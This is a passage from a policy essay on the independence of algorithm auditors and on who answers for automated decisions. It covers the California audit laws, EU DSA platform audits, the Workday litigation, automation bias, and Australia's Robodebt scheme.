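The ban on auditing one's own work helps because a consultant who designed a company's bias controls has an incentive to find them sound. The weaker rule on later employment is a loss, since an auditor can now finish an audit on Friday and begin job talks with the auditee on Monday. In 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed amendments to restrict such moves further.

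The auditor's report must give the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate. It must also state whether the auditee followed its own safety rules. The auditor must sign the report and keep the records for at least ten years. But the report goes to the auditee, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the agency. Job applicants could look up an auditor's registration number without learning what the auditor found. They can report misconduct to the agency, but they will rarely see evidence of it. The auditor's employees are more likely to see it, and the law forbids auditors to silence or punish employees who report violations.

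Licensed accountants must register too, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's code and attestation standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. This arrangement spares accountants a second set of rules and gives them an advantage over computer scientists, who have no comparable licensed profession.

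Registration is much weaker than a licence. The agency can adopt further professional standards and remove auditors who break the rules, but AB 1405 sets no examination or minimum qualification. Under the law, reasonable payment from the auditee is not in itself a conflict of interest. The auditee therefore still chooses and pays the auditor, and the law does not provide for back-checks. In these respects California's system resembles the one Gujarat replaced, but it lacks that system's three-year limit.

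### Voluntary verification

The second law, SB 813, creates a more select group of auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must publish the criteria for joining and the procedures for suspending or expelling a member. Applicants must show that they can assess the risks of AI systems and explain their methods. Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding relevant to its independence.

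No company has to use a verifier. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a company that does may pay the verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The company is not allowed to control the verifier's conclusions, but it can still choose the most lenient verifier the agency has approved.

Earlier drafts of the law would have given certification more legal weight. One gave certified developers a defence if their AI injured someone, and a later one required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Developers would have paid well for that protection, and lenient certifiers would have profited most. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive.

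Legislators also dropped a commission that would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the bill. The agency will instead consult working groups and draw on existing standards.

### Arguments over the California laws

Supporters of independent AI audits compare them to financial audits. In an analysis published by the California Legislature, the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, AB 1405's author, argues that independent audits can identify risks and build public trust in AI, as financial audits do in capital markets. The head of the Transparency Coalition told legislators that businesses could not work without audited accounts. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the senator behind SB 813, also argues in his office's press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's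 Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California has to act because the federal government will not.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed technology-industry associations, including TechCA, among the opponents of the 2025 draft of AB 1405. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", arguing that auditors had no objective standards and nobody could judge their quality. Its representative warned that a registry without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing.

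The Chamber has a point, because under the final law auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which implies that some are missing. Customers may also mistake a registration number for a mark of quality, although the registry must carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it. But waiting for standards would leave the public without even a list of who conducts these audits. The later start date gives standard-setters two more years, and weak standards will be easier to spot because auditors must disclose which ones they use.

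Investors read a company's audited accounts, but an auditee might never release its report under AB 1405. This difference weakens supporters' comparison with financial audit.

### Platform audits in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already applies the same payment model to very large platforms and search engines, which must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they comply with the Act. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and must leave after ten years. The detailed EU rules, which Lexaris reproduces, extend the independence conditions to subcontractors.

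These rules are stricter than California's, but a client can still influence the terms of its audit. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that Facebook's owner, Meta, and its auditor, EY, had agreed in their contract that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. For its criteria, EY mostly copied the Act's wording and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had them. For example, Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. An auditor who accepts that definition can check whether Facebook met its own limit, but not whether 72 hours is fast enough.

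EY also gave no conclusion on Facebook's compliance with 14 of the Act's provisions, because the European Commission was investigating the company and might have evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for such gaps. Auditors understandably fear contradicting the Commission, but their audits then lack conclusions on the duties about which regulators have the most doubt.

An auditor who takes a harder line can be replaced, as happened at the social network X. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one of 19 to reach negative conclusions on how a company met its duties to manage risks to society. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, recounts that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation, and then hired BDO. In the second round of audits, BDO reached no conclusion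 on the duties under investigation. It addressed its *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) to the directors of X's European company.

One case cannot show why X changed auditors. Of the 19 companies, 17 kept theirs, and most of those had received some negative conclusions. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the audit firm KPMG's magazine Compact, reports negative conclusions in every first-round report except Wikipedia's. In the second round, 19 of the 21 platforms whose reports had appeared received negative opinions. KPMG conducts some of these audits and benefits from making them look rigorous, but the count is easy to verify. It shows that auditors do report failures by the clients who pay them.

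The subject of auditors' negative findings matters more than how often they make them. A company can fix a missing notice or a late report cheaply, and a negative finding about one need not endanger the auditor's contract. A finding that a recommendation algorithm endangers the public would threaten the company's business. In the first round of audits, most auditors checked whether companies had a documented process for assessing such risks, but did not form their own view of the risks.

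The market is also small, with EY, Deloitte and KPMG conducting 17 of the first 19 audits. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, had warned that the habits of traditional audit firms could weaken the Act. A firm that audits a platform's algorithms may also earn fees for work on the platform's accounts, in which case being strict would put more than one contract at risk.

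Albert points out that other EU audit regimes make companies change auditors periodically to protect independence. Rotation alone would not have protected FTI, because a company that must change auditors can use the rule to drop a strict one. Rotation would work better if someone other than the company picked the replacement.

### Auditing the most advanced models

Researchers have made similar proposals for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Miles Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes giving outside auditors secure access to leading developers' confidential information. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that work in this area also proposes safeguards against auditor capture, the risk that auditors come to serve the companies they examine. In 2026, Illinois went further than California's voluntary scheme by requiring frontier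 developers to be audited. Such a requirement guarantees work for auditors, but it also makes the choice of auditor more important, because a company that doesn't want an audit will look for a lenient auditor.

### Comparing the arrangements

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. Self-review gets 0 and a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. A separate organisation that the auditee pays gets 2. For a 3, someone other than the auditee must appoint and pay the auditor, who must also have enforceable rights of access. They designed the scale for audits of AI agents, but it fits the other cases reasonably well:

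| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York bias audits, DSA audits, AB 1405 | Auditee | Auditee | 2 | Auditee can shop for leniency |
| SB 813 | Auditee, from a list the state approves | Auditee | 2 | Auditee can choose the most lenient on the list, or nobody |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | 3 | Needs many interchangeable auditors |
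| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | Auditee, at a fixed price | Between 2 and 3 | Same |
| State audit office | The office itself | Taxpayers | 3 | Few audits, almost all of government |
| Outside researchers | The researchers | Grants and donors | Below 3 | No right to see records |

Under the same scheme, an audit is only as independent as its least independent part, so a score of 3 here means little if the auditor relies on logs that the auditee could have altered.

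Gujarat's present system is probably the best model for routine audits of hiring or credit software. The audited company pays, which spares the taxpayer, but it cannot choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. For the few companies that must be audited under the DSA, the Commission could appoint the auditor and bill the company.

### A trial for algorithm audits

A regulator could repeat the Gujarat experiment with hiring software and separately test the parts that Duflo and colleagues had to test together. It would randomly assign employers to four groups and set the same flat fee for all.

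| | No back-checks | Back-checks on 20% of audits |
|---|---|---|
| Employer chooses the auditor | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Regulator assigns the auditor at random | Group 3 | Group 4 |

To measure accuracy, a separate team would redo every audit in the four groups from the original records, without telling the first auditors until the trial was over. The main outcome would be the share of audits that reported a materially better result than the second team found.

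Suppose 30% of audits in group 1 were too favourable, and the regulator wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15% in any other group, at the 5% level:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 118

A trial with four groups would need about 470 audits, roughly the number of plants in the Gujarat experiment, and more if audits by the same firm tended to share faults. Gerchick and colleagues found only 116 published audits in the first 16 months of New York's law, so the city would first have to get more employers to comply. If group 3 did as well as group 4, regulators could save the cost of back-checks. If group 2 did as well as group 4, employers could keep choosing their auditors.

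## Who answers for a decision after an audit?

Even an independent auditor only writes a report. Someone else has to repay the claimant, discipline the manager or switch off the model. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

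For the benefits office, the forum might be an appeal tribunal, a court or a parliamentary committee. These bodies rarely have the time or skill to examine a model, so they can learn things from an audit that they would otherwise miss. But an office that publishes a critical audit has not answered to anyone until a body with some power over it asks for an explanation.

### One stopped payment

Suppose the office stopped a claimant's payment on 7 March, even though her claim was in order. A supervisor had lowered the threshold from 70 to 60 for 11 days, including that day. The tax authority's data feed had left her income blank, and the model treated the blank as zero. Her declared income therefore looked wrong, and she scored 66 instead of the 41 she would have scored with the right figure. An officer confirmed the flag in four seconds and gave the reason as "income discrepancy".

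Everyone involved can blame somebody else. The software company told customers in its manual not to send blank fields, but the office thinks the software should have rejected them. The supervisor never touched her file. The officer saw an income of zero on the screen and had a backlog. The auditor reported the unapproved threshold, as it should have, but her file was not among the 60 it sampled.

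If any one of these mistakes had not happened, she would have kept her payment. The model would not have flagged her at a threshold of 70 or with her real income, and an officer who opened the tax record would have found a blank instead of a zero. All of the mistakes were therefore necessary for the outcome, so asking whose mistake made the difference doesn't show how to divide the blame.

Her position can be simpler because the office made the decision and can pay her, then argue with the company about the cost. If the office publishes the audit report, her adviser can see that the threshold was wrong from 3 to 13 March and ask a tribunal to order the release of her score. The tribunal still has to decide whether the office owes her anything.

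To reconstruct what happened, it would need these records:

| Who holds it | Record | Entry in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Model version, with changes and test results | A version that treats blank income as zero |
| Benefits office | Inputs as the model received them | Income blank |
| Benefits office | Score, threshold in force and who set it | 66, against an unapproved 60 |
| Officer | Documents opened, and whether the officer overrode the flag | None opened, no override |
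| Officer | Reason given | "Income discrepancy" |
| Auditor | Files sampled, tests run and gaps in the evidence | Threshold lapse found, her file not sampled |

Organisations often lack some of these. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, says that companies tend to keep a service's inputs and outputs but not to record which model version, settings and thresholds produced each result. Suppliers may hold what is missing. If each of six items (version, inputs, score, threshold, override and reason) were independently missing in just 5% of cases, the office could fully reconstruct only about 74% (0.95^6) of its decisions.

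### When a score is itself the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a company that only supplies a score can be responsible for a decision. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her score from the German credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details and argued that its customers made the decisions.

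The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The Court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the person could be left without an explanation, because the lender making the decision would not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to tell her. A bureau in this position needs a legal ground for its scoring, such as consent or a specific law, and people can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

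The Court did not define "strongly". An auditor of the benefits office could test the score's influence by mixing flagged files with ordinary ones and hiding the score on a random half of the flagged files. If officers stopped payment in 60% of the flagged files when they saw the score and 25% when they didn't, seeing the score would have raised the rate by 35 percentage points. A high rate of agreement with the flags would not be enough to show this effect, since officers might have made the same decisions without the score. A court would still have to decide whether a 35-point increase was enough to count as "strongly".

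### What the provider and the deployer owe

The EU AI Act divides duties in advance between the provider of a high-risk system and its deployer. The provider must design the system to record events automatically and to let people oversee it, write instructions for its use, and keep the technical documentation for ten years. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

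In the stopped-payment case, the company would have to justify a design that turned blanks into zeros, and the office would have to justify the data feed and giving an officer four seconds for each file. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties, for example by substantially modifying a system or putting its own name on it. Changing a threshold that the instructions let customers change would probably not count as a substantial modification.

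These duties will not apply to most such systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, the Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the claimant appealed in October, the office might already have lawfully deleted the log from March.

The Act also gives her no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. New EU rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software. They provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a stopped payment alone would not qualify.

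### The vendor in court

American courts are deciding whether job applicants can hold a software vendor directly responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. According to the 2024 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court, N.D. California), he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

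Workday argued that the federal discrimination laws cover employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. Judge Rita Lin agreed that Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. But those laws also cover an employer's agents, and employers cannot escape liability by handing hiring to someone else. She let the case continue because employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage" (quoted in Law and the Workplace, 2024). This early in a case, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the software discriminated against anyone.

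In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. She replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed for people who live and applied for jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a stand-in for disability. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools make no hiring decisions and consider only qualifications.

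More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and refuse the other proposed class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's argument that for most of the 15,000 "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Employers switch the features on and configure them, and the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

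Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people join such a case after being rejected, so their applications would mostly have failed at both kinds of employer. But it does show that a rejection does not prove the software was involved. To prove that, an applicant needs a record of the score, which only the vendor or the employer could have kept.

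### Passing liability to the customer

Even if a vendor is at fault, its contract may leave the customer to pay most of the cost. Suppose a software fault stopped 200 people's payments, and correcting each case cost the benefits office €1,500, or €300,000 in total. If the contract limited the vendor's liability to its yearly fee of €40,000, taxpayers would pay the remaining €260,000, and the vendor would have little financial reason to look for further faults.

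The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised this kind of arrangement on 14 September 2026. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who often have less power and are less able to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) reports that the committee proposed due diligence duties for everyone in the supply chain, varying with their role and the risk. High-risk systems would also need approval before anyone could supply or use them.

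The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, had made the opposite case in July, arguing that victims already have remedies in areas such as contract, negligence and product liability, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The taskforce expects liability to be allocated mainly by contract, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. It also thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain, according to *AI liability clarified?* Executives from Meta and Microsoft, who gave evidence to the committee in February, concentrated instead on differences between countries' rules. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology companies would welcome more consistency.

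The taskforce has a good point about general-purpose models, because a developer cannot anticipate everything that customers will build. The point does not apply to a company that sells software specifically for screening applicants or benefit claims, since it can easily foresee a wrongful rejection. A contract can also share risk sensibly if the customer can negotiate. A government department may be able to insist on a higher limit on the vendor's liability, but a small employer usually has to accept the vendor's terms.

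### A person who must agree

Many laws try to secure accountability by putting a person between an automated system's output and the decision. California's governor signed one such law, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a predecessor in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). From 1 July 2027, California employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated system's output. The law does not cover hiring, so it would not have helped Mobley.

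An employer who relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate its output. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must notify the employee that it relied primarily on the system and provide a person to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

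Enforcement is less impressive. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reports a penalty of $500 per violation and the removal of a provision that let workers sue for damages. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor has to act instead, although the remedies include giving workers their jobs back.

SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) asks whether someone who checks a machine's output against the machine's own numbers has made a decision at all. The concern is reasonable, because the reviewer may use either the data behind the output or other relevant information. In the stopped-payment case, an officer who looked at the model's input screen would have seen an income of zero, which would have seemed to support the flag. The officer would have had to check the original tax record to find the mistake.

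Reviewers can also miss mistakes even when the evidence is in front of them. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans and rate how suspicious each one looked. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had made the suggestion wrong for 12 scans.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
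|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The experiment was small, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. It also used different scans for the right and wrong suggestions, so harder scans might explain some of the gap. But a fall from about 80% to 20% is very large, and even the most experienced group gave a wrong rating more than half the time. A benefits officer with less training and four seconds per file is unlikely to do better.

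A reviewer can still make a difference with enough time, separate evidence and the authority to disagree. Without these, the reviewer is mostly there to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. The officer who confirmed the flag on 7 March could face discipline, while the manager who set a target of 900 files an hour would not. An auditor should therefore report how much time officers have and what happens to those who often override the model.

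### Robodebt

The Australian government ran an unlawful system, known as Robodebt, for about four years while one reviewer after another looked at it. The scheme is unusually well documented because a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, which reported in July 2023, obtained internal emails, drafts and legal advice.

People on benefits reported their earnings to the welfare agency every fortnight. The agency's software compared these reports with the yearly earnings figures that employers had given the tax office. If the figures did not match, the agency asked the person to explain. When somebody did not answer, or could not find payslips from years before, the software spread the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

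This gives absurd results for people with irregular work. Suppose a student received A$500 a fortnight for half a year with no income, then left benefits and earned A$26,000 in the other half. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software would reduce the student's entitlement by A$450 a fortnight and demand:

13 × A$450 = A$5,850

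The student would owe nothing. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, but the new system began about 20,000 a week.

| Year | Who examined it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyers | Advised that averaging did not fit the law, but the government went ahead without changing it |
| 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal | Ruled that averages did not prove a debt. The agency neither appealed nor changed the scheme |
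| 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Criticised the letters and the lack of help, but did not rule on legality |
| 2017 | The accounting and consulting firm PwC | Received nearly A$1 million for a review but never delivered a final report |
| 2018 | An outside law firm | Drafted advice that averaging was unlawful. Officials left it as a draft |
| 2019 | Federal Court | Declared a debt invalid after the government conceded the case |

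These reviews failed for different reasons. The tribunal could cancel only the debt in front of it, and it did not publish rulings of this kind, so other people could not use them. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, whose report the government then cited to defend the scheme. PwC and the law firm worked for the departments they were reviewing, and those departments could leave unwelcome work unfinished. When one woman took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the agency wiped it before a judge could rule.

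A test case finally worked because it was in a court whose ruling the government could not ignore. Ministers stopped the use of averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, days before the Court declared Deanna Amato's debt invalid.

By then the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. It repaid the money and settled a class action for A$112 million in 2020, then agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times. Those still employed faced penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotion. Taxpayers bore most of the financial cost of a scheme that had already harmed benefit recipients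 in other ways.

A better model audit might not have stopped this, since the software did what officials intended. Several people had already written down the useful finding, that the law did not allow averaging. Reviewers needed the power to publish that finding or take it to court without the agency's permission.

### Should auditors answer to the people affected?

People who lose money because of a careless audit rarely have a claim against the auditor. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who had relied on its accounts when buying shares. A benefits claimant is in an even weaker position, because she never read the audit report and so did not rely on it.

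Product certification offers a closer precedent. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017, the EU Court of Justice held that a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland has no general duty to inspect products or make surprise visits, but must act when it has evidence that a product may not meet the rules. The court left compensation to national law, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The women who received the implants had not hired the certifier either, but its approval was supposed to protect them.

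Liability could correct the incentive to please a client. In the earlier example, an honest report cost the auditor €200,000 in future profits, while a softened one cost only €100,000 on average because the chance of a scandal was 5%. If harmed people could also recover €3 million from the auditor after a scandal, the expected cost of softening the report would rise to €250,000, more than the cost of an honest report.

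Auditors have a serious objection to unlimited liability. They see a sample of files, often through access that the auditee controls, and a court may, in hindsight, treat every fault they missed as carelessness. If they faced unlimited claims, they would charge more, narrow their conclusions or refuse to audit the systems that most need it. Small specialist firms might be unable to get insurance, which would leave the work to the largest accounting firms.

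A narrower duty would answer much of that objection. Auditors could be liable, up to their share of the harm, for negligently giving a false conclusion or leaving out a serious fault they had found. They would not be liable for faults outside the scope and access they had disclosed. The auditor in the stopped-payment case reported the threshold lapse and the size of its sample, so it would owe the claimant nothing, but it would owe her part of her loss if it had found the lapse and agreed to leave it out.
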